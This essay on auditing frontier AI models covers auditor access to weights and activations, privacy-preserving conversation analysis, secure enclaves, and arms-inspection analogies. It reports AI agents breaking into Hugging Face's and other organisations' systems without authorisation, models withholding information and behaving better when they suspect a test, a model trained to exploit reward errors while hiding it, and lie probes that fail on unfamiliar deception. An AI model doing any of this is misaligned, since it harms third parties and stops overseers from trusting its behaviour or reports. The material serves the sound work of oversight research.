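Separate tests are less good at measuring how well a safeguard works. Suppose a developer allows adult nudity and has trained its model never to sexualise a child. The tests show that the model has both underlying abilities, which the developer already knew. The developer needs to know whether the training fails once in ten attempts or once in ten million, and how a determined user could make it fail more often. Testing the filter alone doesn't show what the generator does with a request that gets past it. There is no obvious way to find out without trying to make the safeguard fail, and the case for a legal exception is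 strongest here.

The exception could still be narrow. Software could classify each image and delete it before anyone saw it, and testers could stop once they had enough failures to estimate a rate. These limits would reduce the harm that the defence permits, but testers would still need the defence because each image would still legally count as made.

### Test sets as hazards

A good safety test can be dangerous. A list of the most worrying questions about a weapon, with answers that an expert has checked, is more useful to an attacker than almost anything a chatbot would say, because a chatbot's user can't tell which parts of its answers are wrong. If many auditors each build their own list, attackers have more places to steal one from.

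Some tests go further and create the dangerous model. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers retrained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. They concluded that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. Testing the ordinary model could not have shown this, but for a while the company held a model that it had deliberately made more dangerous.

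Defenders of restricted testing reply that they don't have to publish or copy any of this material. SecureBio kept its virology questions private. A grader can mark answers without writing down a correct one, and an agency can hold the answer key while the auditor holds only the questions. Keeping the questions private also has a scientific advantage, because a model can't have memorised a test that never appeared in its training data. The reply is persuasive for a handful of specialised bodies but gets weaker as the number of testers grows. That is a reason for Britain to keep its list of authorised organisations short, even if this excludes some good researchers.

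### Results that the public can't check

Secrecy protects the material, but it can also hide bad work. In May 2024, the British institute reported how five leading models handled more than 600 expert-written questions in chemistry and biology, but it kept the questions private and identified the models only by colour. Readers learned that some models performed about as well as people with doctorates, but not which companies had made them, and they couldn't judge whether the questions were any good. A company can exploit this secrecy by announcing that a government has tested its model without saying what the government found. An agency can also exploit it by exaggerating a danger to gain money or powers.

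Outsiders can confirm some facts about a secret finding even when its details are not public. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first. They didn't name the algorithms or describe their methods, but said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected. *The Record*, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the United States, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and concerned algorithms in current use.

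The public therefore has more evidence than the companies' word, even though the attack has not been described publicly. People who run computer systems can also act on the warning by moving to the newer standards. But the British agency got its information from an allied government, and intelligence services can use weaknesses in encryption for their own purposes. Nobody outside this group can tell whether publication is being delayed longer than safety requires.

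Cryptography is also an unusually easy case, because a mathematical weakness can be demonstrated. A sceptical expert can hand over an encrypted message and see whether it comes back decrypted. Nobody can demonstrate in the same way that a model wouldn't give much help to someone making a biological weapon. That claim rests on a judgement about people, laboratories and skill, and two well-informed agencies could disagree about it.

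For claims of this kind, a second opinion from people with clearance is worth more than a confident statement from the first tester. The board that reviewed the American telephone-records programme is a good precedent, since its members could read the secret files. Testers could also safely publish details such as which version of a model they examined and for how long, whether its safeguards were on, and whether any of the experts disagreed with the conclusion.

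## Do auditors need a model's weights?

Secrecy law limited what each side could know in the nuclear tests, but the developer usually decides whether an outside auditor can look inside a model, and it has commercial reasons to refuse. In practice auditors make three different kinds of request, though people often argue as if the only choices were a chat window and a copy of the weights. Most of the evidence concerns the two kinds that don't involve handing over a copy.

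### A copy, a look inside, or the records

An auditor with its own copy of the weights can repeat a test years after the developer has withdrawn the model, but the extra copy could be stolen.

Asking to inspect a model on the developer's machines is a smaller request than asking for its weights. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers for the next. These numbers, called activations, change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training. An auditor can record activations through an interface or at the developer's office without receiving the weights.

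Auditors also ask for documents and logs, such as records of how the developer trained the model, unpublished test results, and transcripts of what the model did. These may contain trade secrets or users' conversations, but nobody can use them to run the model.

### The claim that questions and answers aren't enough

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, published by Stephen Casper and colleagues in 2024, is the standard reference for the argument that auditors need deeper access. An auditor who can only query a model has to guess which inputs will make it misbehave. With white-box access, which includes the weights, the auditor can calculate how a small change to each part of an input would shift the output, and use this to find inputs that defeat the safeguards. The auditor can also study how the model represents an idea internally, or fine-tune the model to bring out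 an ability that safety training has hidden.

Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see documents, which they called "outside-the-box" access. They discussed interfaces that would let auditors use some white-box methods while the developer kept the weights, and didn't propose sending the weights to every auditor.

Charnock and colleagues applied these ideas to dangerous-capability evaluations. They suggest three levels of access, because the EU's Code of Practice promises evaluators "appropriate" access without defining it. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update. A significant jump in capability might call for grey-box access and substantial information. White-box access and comprehensive information might suit a model whose abilities have changed drastically, or one whose release depends on the evaluation's result.

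Deeper access should help evaluators correct errors in both directions. An evaluator who can look inside a model may find a danger that its answers didn't reveal, and one with more time can rerun an alarming test and discover that the danger was overstated. Black-box access also varies a lot in quality. Evaluators learn much more about the worst a model could do if the developer turns off its filters and lets them question a version that doesn't refuse.

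Casper is an author of both papers, so the second isn't independent confirmation of the first. Their arguments rest mainly on what each method makes possible, and neither paper measures how much an audit improves with more access.

### Models that notice the test

Recent models sometimes recognise a test and behave better because of it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that evaluators must now assume this affects every black-box result.

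Apollo and OpenAI tested the effect by editing the written-out reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed passages in which the model speculated that it was in a test, its rate of covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In the reverse experiment, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who measured only the unedited model in the first experiment would have understated the problem by nearly half. An auditor can run this experiment without the weights, but needs an interface that accepts altered reasoning, which standard black-box access doesn't provide.

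Reading the reasoning won't help if the model doesn't write its suspicion down. Anthropic looked for signs of unstated awareness in the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found them at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. Another Anthropic method, which translates activations into sentences, found signs of unstated awareness 16% of the time. These techniques are new and their results are hard to compare, but they all detected something a reader of the transcript would have missed.

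Apollo therefore asks for access to the model's raw reasoning and activations, to fine-tuning, and to versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer has a way to suppress a model's awareness of being tested, outside evaluators should be able to use it too. They should also get any other access that the developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that outside evaluators don't need it. This reverses the burden of proof in the proportionality test.

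Apollo would probably gain work from these rules, but its list doesn't include a copy of the weights. It expects the most sensitive work to take place in isolated environments.

### Finding an objective that somebody planted

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, compared auditors who had different access but worked on the same problem. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second program that scores its answers. The researchers taught a language model about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, then trained it to exploit those errors and conceal that it was doing so. Four teams tried to work out what was wrong with it.

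Three of the teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it did not find the objective.

This game, which supporters of deeper access often cite, doesn't show that the losing team failed because it lacked the weights. That team also lacked the training data, which included documents describing the errors. A team that could search those documents had a good chance of finding the answer without studying the model's internals. There was also only one losing team, and it may have been unlucky or less skilled. The game is good evidence that some auditors need more than a chat window, but it doesn't show whether they need the weights or the training data. The winners could have done the same work on the developer's servers, without taking the model away.

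### Access, data and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, separated some factors that the game had combined. In place of human auditors, they trained small neural networks, called probes, to do three auditing jobs. The lowest level of access was the model's output alone, and each higher level added one more internal layer, working back from the output end. They also varied the number of queries each probe could learn from and the probe's size, which represented the auditor's computing power. They ran every combination 64 times to separate real differences from luck.

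#### Fairness

In the first job, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and gave the probe between 4 and 100 of a classifier's answers at a time.

Seeing inside the classifier reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale where the gap itself can't exceed 1. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and for all but the smallest probes, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so it can be calculated from the outputs alone. If an auditor wants to know whether a hiring tool favours men, a company that refuses to reveal the tool's internals can reasonably offer more queries instead.

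#### Falsified answers

A dishonest company might reply to an auditor's query with the answer its model gave to a different query. To imitate this, the researchers trained another 1,500 small classifiers and swapped some of their responses. They chose substitutes that reversed the classifier's verdict but had similar confidence, so that the false response looked plausible.

They measured success with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If a detector gives every response a suspicion score, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen false response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5.

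Probes given only the classifier's verdict stayed at an AUROC of about 0.5, regardless of their size or number of queries, because a yes or no alone carries no information about the query that produced it. On average, adding the raw score behind the verdict raised AUROC by 0.08. The layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05, probably because it still held information about the query that later layers had lost. More queries helped once the probe had access to the classifier's internals, but only up to about 100 per classifier.

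This is the clearest result in favour of internal access, but the experiment didn't test invented signals. Its imaginary company sent genuine signals from the wrong query, and a more determined cheat could invent signals to match the right one. Goyal and colleagues think it would be difficult to fake many layers consistently, which is plausible but untested.

#### Lies

In the third job, the probe had to decide whether a language model's reply was a lie. The job used four openly available models with 24 to 72 billion weights each. The examples came from an existing collection in which a model answers whether a statement is true, sometimes after being told to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model got the statement wrong when told to deceive but answered it correctly without the instruction. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instruction.

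Here, most of the benefit of seeing internal layers came from the first one. The layer nearest the output added 0.13 to AUROC on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one internal layer.

Small differences between AUROC figures above 0.9 can matter a lot in practice. An auditor has to choose a score above which to raise the alarm, and false alarms are a serious problem when most replies are honest. The last column of this table converts each figure into the share of lies a detector would catch if it wrongly flagged 1% of honest replies. The conversion is only illustrative because it assumes that the scores for lies and for honest replies follow two bell curves of equal width, which real scores may not do.

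| What the probe had | AUROC | Lies caught |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no internal layers | 0.90 | 30% |
| 100 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.92 | 37% |
| 3,000 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.98 | 72% |
| 3,000 transcripts, every layer tested | 0.99 | 83% |
| The same, on unfamiliar kinds of lie | 0.67 | 4% |

Goyal and colleagues conclude that, on average, more data doesn't make up for missing access. A company could fairly reply that thirty times as many transcripts came close, and that for one of the four models, Mistral, extra data made up the difference. The benefit of access also varied by model, with access to all the layers adding 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma, so a rule based on one model could require too much or too little access to another.

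The most worrying result is in the last row of the table, which shows how the trained probes did on kinds of lie they had never seen, such as a model pretending not to know something when the user has announced a harmful purpose. Even with full access and the most data, AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, in which a model under similar pressure picks a different answer from the one it would normally give, probes for two of the models did no better than chance. More data generally made this problem slightly worse, and more access sometimes did too. The probes may have learned to detect traces of the instruction to deceive instead of anything common to all lies.

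Because auditors mostly worry about deception that nobody has catalogued, this limits what they can currently expect from internal access. An auditor who sees every activation but relies on a detector trained on the wrong examples might approve a deceptive model with more confidence than an auditor who has seen only the model's answers.

#### What the experiment leaves out

The fairness and falsification results come from tiny classifiers with five inputs each, and may not hold for a large language model. The lie detectors learned from labelled examples, which an auditor of a new model might not have. The paper's main comparisons use whichever of the 64 runs scored best on the test itself. An auditor couldn't select a run this way in practice, so those scores are somewhat too high. A better detector, however, might get more out of the same access.

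Access in this experiment included the model's activations, but not its weights, its training data or the ability to fine-tune it. The results can therefore support a request to look inside a model, but they can't show that an auditor gains anything by taking a copy of the weights.

### Six days at OpenAI

In practice, auditors negotiate for access, and the terms can matter more than the technical level of access. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one employee of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their access in unusual detail.

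The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked to include. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover. The scope excluded how the agents' behaviour arose in training, how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, and how OpenAI planned to fix the problem. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

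The investigators worked from logs. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much broader one, bringing the total to about 1,300. To check what might still be missing, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript each came from. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Without that check, they would have had to rely on OpenAI's word that the records were complete.

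They couldn't question the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. A copy of the weights would have solved that problem, but so would a rule requiring a developer to keep such a model available on its own servers until an investigation ends.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in their private version, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one, so they paraphrased some of the others. They could still say whether a redaction had removed something important. METR stands by its conclusions, but admits that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. Full access to the weights would not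 have reduced that pressure.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much an auditor can learn from documents. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and promised to update its review if changes to the public version materially affected its opinions. It also ran a pilot assessment of four companies, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* opens with a statement that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such statements let readers judge whether withheld evidence matters without seeing it.

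In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on a single source, Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but did neither. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low. However, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An auditor with only the weights and the public report would probably have missed this, because a company's monitoring system isn't part of its model.

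The next assessment was more thorough and looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Between August and October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal figures on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

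METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, including one unwelcome to Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

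春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that, since October, six METR staff have had company computers, office space, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic has no veto over their published risk analysis. This improves on the terms of the October review, although November's redactions show that a company can give up its veto and still keep most of the evidence from the public.

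Preparing records for an outsider can itself uncover problems. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while gathering material METR had requested, staff noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, and then found a fourth incident. They then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

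### Which questions need which access

The evidence supports different access for different audits:

| What the auditor wants to know | What the work requires |
|---|---|
| Whether a model treats two groups differently | Its outputs, and plenty of queries |
| How much help a determined attacker could get from it | A version with few safeguards, and fine-tuning through an interface |
| Whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test | Its raw reasoning, a way to alter that reasoning, and activations |
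| Whether the company is sending the model's real answers | Activations, and some assurance that they are genuine |
| What happened in an incident | Logs that the auditor can check for gaps, interviews and, ideally, the model involved |
| Whether the company's safeguards work as it claims | Unredacted documents, and staff who can explain them |

None of these questions clearly requires a copy of the weights. Auditors have good reason to look at activations when they suspect deception, but this method has failed on unfamiliar lies, so a clean result does not prove honesty. For incidents and company safeguards, the records matter most, and it would be a mistake for an auditor to use all its bargaining power to get access to the model.

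A copy of the weights is more useful when the auditor has to keep its questions secret from the developer, as when a government agency tests a model with classified questions. A copy also protects the auditor against a developer that might delete the model or cut off access during the audit. An auditor might also want a copy if it thinks the developer's servers are returning false data. But a developer willing to fake data could also hand over the weights of a different, better-behaved model, so the auditor would still need a way to confirm that the copy matches the model people use.

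The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let auditors see whatever is "reasonably necessary". If Congress passed it, an auditor looking for deception would have a strong claim to see the model's activations, but an auditor who asked for a copy of the weights would have to name an experiment that couldn't be run on the developer's own machines.

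## Can oversight work with less exposure?

A request for access fails the necessity test if a less intrusive method would work as well, so an auditor who wants a copy of a model's weights has to name an experiment that can't be done without one. The same test applies to a company that wants to read conversations and a tester who wants classified facts. Many disputes about access therefore depend on what the less intrusive methods can do. Engineers have improved these methods a good deal since 2024, and some now run on real users' conversations or on a commercial model.

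### Summarising conversations that nobody reads

At the end of 2024, Anthropic published a system for studying how people use Claude without employees reading their chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A language model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
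2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers whose numbers are close together.
3. The system discards any group that comes from too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.
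6. The system sorts the groups into a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with "writing" and work down to narrower topics.

Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics. Clio assigned them to the right category with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, the final descriptions contained no private information. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, whereas a person who spent one minute on each would need nearly 1,700 hours. These results are from an early version, and Anthropic ran the tests itself.

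This kind of analysis can find misuse that someone reading single chats would miss. Clio grouped many accounts that were asking for search-engine keywords on one topic. None of the conversations broke the rules by itself, but the accounts turned out to be an automated spam network, and Anthropic banned them. Clio also showed that Anthropic's safety filters were wrongly flagging job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Correcting such errors means reviewers open fewer innocent people's chats.

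### Why summaries can't find one attacker

Someone planning a shooting alone doesn't form a pattern. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. This is because its third step deletes small groups to protect the people in them. If Jesse Van Rootselaar's messages had formed a group of their own, a system like Clio would have deleted it.

For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and it can trace results to individual accounts. A few authorised staff see these results and may then read flagged conversations. The privacy tests of the research version are weak evidence of how well this version protects privacy, because it lacks two of the protections they covered.

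Google's researchers have since replaced some of Clio's informal protections with a mathematical one. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the published result. Their system adds random noise when it groups conversations and counts keywords, and a language model then writes descriptions from the noisy keywords. The general rule compares two sets of data that differ by a single conversation:

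P(result with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

*P* is the probability of getting a particular result. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure. Suppose ε is 1 and δ is negligible. If the system would raise an alarm 1% of the time without an attacker's conversation, including that conversation can increase the rate to at most about 2.7%. The guarantee hides attackers as well as innocent users, and better engineering can't change that.

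A company can therefore usually measure how common some kind of misuse is, or check whether its filters misfire, without human readers. When it is looking for one person who plans to kill someone, these tools can help improve its filters, but somebody still has to read what the filters flag.

### Newer systems and a successful attack

Google has since combined differential privacy with secure hardware. According to Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, outsiders can inspect what the servers are able to do with the data. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) extends the approach to how people generate and edit images. Other designs exist, and *SHIP* (2026) considers five methods with this kind of guarantee.

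Anthropic renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and in 2026 let three outside teams, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, design their own studies. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations, and the teams received only descriptions and counts. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the pilot was slow and took a lot of work, and that mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying chats. The teams tested their questions on a public collection of conversations, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude users' conversations.

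If a model has to say what went wrong in each conversation and can't answer "nothing", it will find a problem every time, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). An overseer could mistake the result for evidence of widespread misuse and use it to argue for reading more chats.

Before Anthropic released the results, privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify anyone in them. They failed, although they linked one group to a popular open-source project. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes a more successful attack on a local copy of Clio loaded with invented medical chats. The attacker knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and could plant chats in the system. The attack revealed the person's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and its confident answers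 were almost never wrong.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because planted chats would have to be selected by random sampling. If a hypothetical study sampled one conversation in 1,000, an attacker who needed 50 planted chats in the sample would have to submit about 50,000, and the victim's own chat would have only a 0.1% chance of being included. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside studies give people who know the design a motive and an opportunity to attack, a risk the Imperial audit didn't consider. Kairouz also worked on Urania, a competing system, but the attack's success doesn't depend on that. The attack would be more worrying if a company shared results from monitoring every conversation, because sampling would no longer protect anyone.

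### Testing a model inside a sealed computer

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer in which the chip encrypts everything in memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Before sending anything, the developer and the auditor each request a signed fingerprint of the software running in the enclave, a check called remote attestation. If the fingerprint matches software that both have approved, the developer sends in the model's weights and the auditor sends in the test questions. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

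*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports the first double-blind test of a company's proprietary model with another organisation's secret questions. The auditing institute AVERI put unpublished safety questions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate set about harmful content. The evaluators had no access to the model's weights, and their questions stayed hidden from Google.

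The protection depends on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not colluding. In this pilot, Google both owned the model and provided the cloud, and its services signed and verified the fingerprint. Some of Google's code also could not be inspected, because replacing it with open-source parts would have taken too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The evaluators still had to trust Google, but they exposed much less than if they had sent their questions through its ordinary interface.

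An enclave's security also depends on who controls the building it is in. SecurityWeek describes an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers placed a device between a computer's processor and its memory and extracted the enclave's keys. The attack requires physical access, which a developer has if the enclave is in its own data centre.

Attestation shows which software ran, but it can't show that the result is fair or correct, as Bicakci (2026) stresses in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*. Testing a model in an enclave also doesn't establish that the public uses the same model. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose publishing the audited model's fingerprint and running the public service in an enclave as well, so that users can check that their answers come from that model.

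### What the sealed test costs

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype was expensive to run because their enclave couldn't use a graphics chip. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on a similar machine without the enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip. They also had to compress the model to make it fit. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge exam and the original scored 58.9%, so they were auditing a slightly worse model.

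Newer chips have removed most of the delay for ordinary questions. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) measured less than 1% extra delay for a fairly large model with long inputs.

Looking inside the model is slower. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on a model with about 744 billion weights. Recording the model's activations took 33–38% longer in an enclave than outside one. That comparison leaves out the slowdown from the recording tool itself, which prevents the computer from using a standard shortcut. In one set of timings, a job that normally took 0.45 seconds took 1.57 with the tool and 2.17 with both the tool and the enclave, almost five times as long. An auditor with a few thousand test questions can tolerate that delay, but a company couldn't run its whole service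 that way. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, Tinfoil, provided the platform and so has an interest in good results, though these figures aren't especially flattering.

People cause more of the delay than computers do. In a 2024 trial, Anthropic and the British institute used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of test data. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Computing took only 71 seconds of that. Two years later, legal agreements and code review were still the main bottleneck in the Gemini pilot.

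### Controlled interfaces and supervised rooms

An auditor who studies activations through a controlled interface to the developer's servers never holds the weights, but may still learn more than the developer intended. Charnock and colleagues point out that the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal its size and parts of its design.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes combining such an interface with an enclave and controlling what leaves it. Limiting the volume of data that can leave would protect the weights well. At one byte per weight, a model with 744 billion weights fills 744 gigabytes, so under a limit of one gigabyte a day, a thief would need about two years to remove a full copy. A volume limit does little to protect design secrets, which can fit in a short note.

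Some work requires a person to see the original records. Charnock and colleagues list precautions from other industries, including reading rooms, escorts and temporary accounts that expire automatically. These let the auditor study a document without taking it away. For material too sensitive even for that, Brundage and colleagues suggest AI-written summaries. The auditor would have to trust the summariser, and *Auditor in a box* explores one possible solution, in which a model that both sides trust runs in a sealed environment.

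| Method | What the auditor can't see | What the developer can't see | What they must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | The weights and any code the developer hides | The questions and, if agreed, the answers | The chip maker, the cloud operator and the approved software |
| Controlled interface | The weights | Little, because the developer runs the model | That the signals are genuine and the limits on exports work |
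| Supervised work on site | Whatever the developer keeps out of the room | The auditor's private notes and reasoning, at most | The auditor's discretion and the completeness of the records |

The last row describes the main difficulty in the six-day investigation at OpenAI, where the investigators had to devise their own check for missing transcripts.

### Inspecting a site that has other secrets

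Arms inspectors faced these problems long before AI auditors did. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets a member state demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory. The site could be a military base or a drug company's laboratory, with many secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

The convention deals with this through managed access. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to testing for chemicals listed in the treaty or their breakdown products. It may also limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random. But if the host gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern in some other way.

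An AI law could copy that duty by requiring a company that refused to show its training records to offer another way to answer the auditor's question, such as an interview or a search that the auditor designed. The precedent is more useful as a model for drafting than as evidence of success. Governments have practised challenge inspections, but no member is known to have requested a real one, so nobody knows how well managed access works against a host with something to hide.

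### A green light for a warhead

To confirm that a country is dismantling nuclear weapons, an inspector needs to know that a container holds a warhead. A radiation detector could establish that, but its readings would also reveal the warhead's design. An information barrier keeps the readings inside a sealed device, which compares them with agreed limits and shows only a green or a red light. In 2000, American scientists demonstrated such a system to Russian visitors at Los Alamos. It checked six properties of a plutonium weapon component, including whether the mass of plutonium exceeded a threshold. Britain and Norway later developed a barrier together and tried it in a 2009 exercise with a mock weapon containing radioactive cobalt.

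The hard part is getting both sides to trust the device. The host worries that it secretly stores the readings, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show green. One solution is to build several identical devices and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart. Remote attestation serves a similar purpose for software. No arms treaty has yet relied on an information barrier to identify warheads.

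A government could apply the idea to AI by putting classified questions and their answer key in an enclave with a developer's model. The enclave would reveal only whether the model's score exceeded an agreed limit. The agency wouldn't get the weights, and the developer wouldn't learn the questions. The agency and the developer would have to set the number of tests in advance, because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. A developer who could keep altering the model and retesting it might work out what the agency considers dangerous.

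A pass-or-fail result also doesn't tell the developer what to fix. In the tests of Claude for nuclear risks, Anthropic needed the government's list of warning signs to build its classifier, and such a result wouldn't have helped with that.

### Harmless-looking surveillance and convenient audits

Tools that expose each person less can make it easier to justify examining everyone. A company that would never pay people to read 100,000 chats can analyse them for $49, and its managers may stop asking whether they need to. The company can also change the tools' privacy protections, as Anthropic does for its safety investigations.

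Defenders of automated analysis should acknowledge that it interferes with privacy and must pass the necessity test, but argue that it needs less justification because it is a smaller intrusion. Attestation could let outsiders check that the minimum group size is still in force, which they can't do from a privacy policy. But it wouldn't reveal a second system that the company ran in secret, so a regulator would still need some access to the company itself.

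A company can also use these tools to limit what auditors find. In the Anthropic pilot, the company had the final say over what data to share. In each study, it redacted or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of the groups it reviewed because they described how users got around its safeguards. It explained each change and let the researchers publish unwelcome findings, but an auditor checking those safeguards would want to see those groups. An interface that omits an important signal also limits what auditors find, without the company having to refuse a request.

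Auditors should choose their own questions and publish a list of what they asked for and didn't get. The company would then have to offer them another way to find the answer, as an inspected country must under the chemical weapons treaty. If every less intrusive method fails, the auditors have the evidence they need to meet the necessity test for wider access.

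## Does access for overseers let attackers in?

An auditor given wider access may hold keys, transcripts or files that other people want to steal. These can be stolen even from an auditor who follows every rule, so the danger is separate from misuse by the auditor. Telephone companies have long faced this danger, because many have built wiretapping functions into their networks for the police.

### Wiretaps on the Greek government

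From 2004 to early 2005, somebody tapped the mobile phones of about 100 Vodafone Greece customers. Prevelakis and Spinellis's *The Athens Affair* lists among them the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, peace activists and an American embassy employee. Unauthorised software in the company's switches, the computers that connect calls, diverted their conversations to 14 prepaid phones, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Tsalikidis and Others v. Greece*. Nobody has found any recordings, so it is unclear how many calls the intruders heard.

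The intruders copied the calls with the network's own wiretapping function, which had been installed without the controls that should have come with it. The function arrived with a software upgrade in early 2003, but Vodafone had not bought the companion program for managing warrants. That program lists authorised taps, so an auditor can compare them with the taps actually running. The comparison might have exposed the intruders, although they had also hidden the numbers they were tapping. Greece's decree on how to carry out lawful interception took effect only on 10 March 2005, two days after Vodafone ordered the removal of the rogue software.

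Nobody knows how the intruders first got in, and an employee may have helped them. They may not have entered through the wiretapping function, but without it they would have had to build their own way of copying calls.

Vodafone then lost much of the evidence. It removed the software immediately, which warned the intruders. It later wiped access logs during an upgrade and destroyed visitors' books under its usual retention policy. The regulator criticised Vodafone for obstructing its investigation, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, and fined it €76 million.

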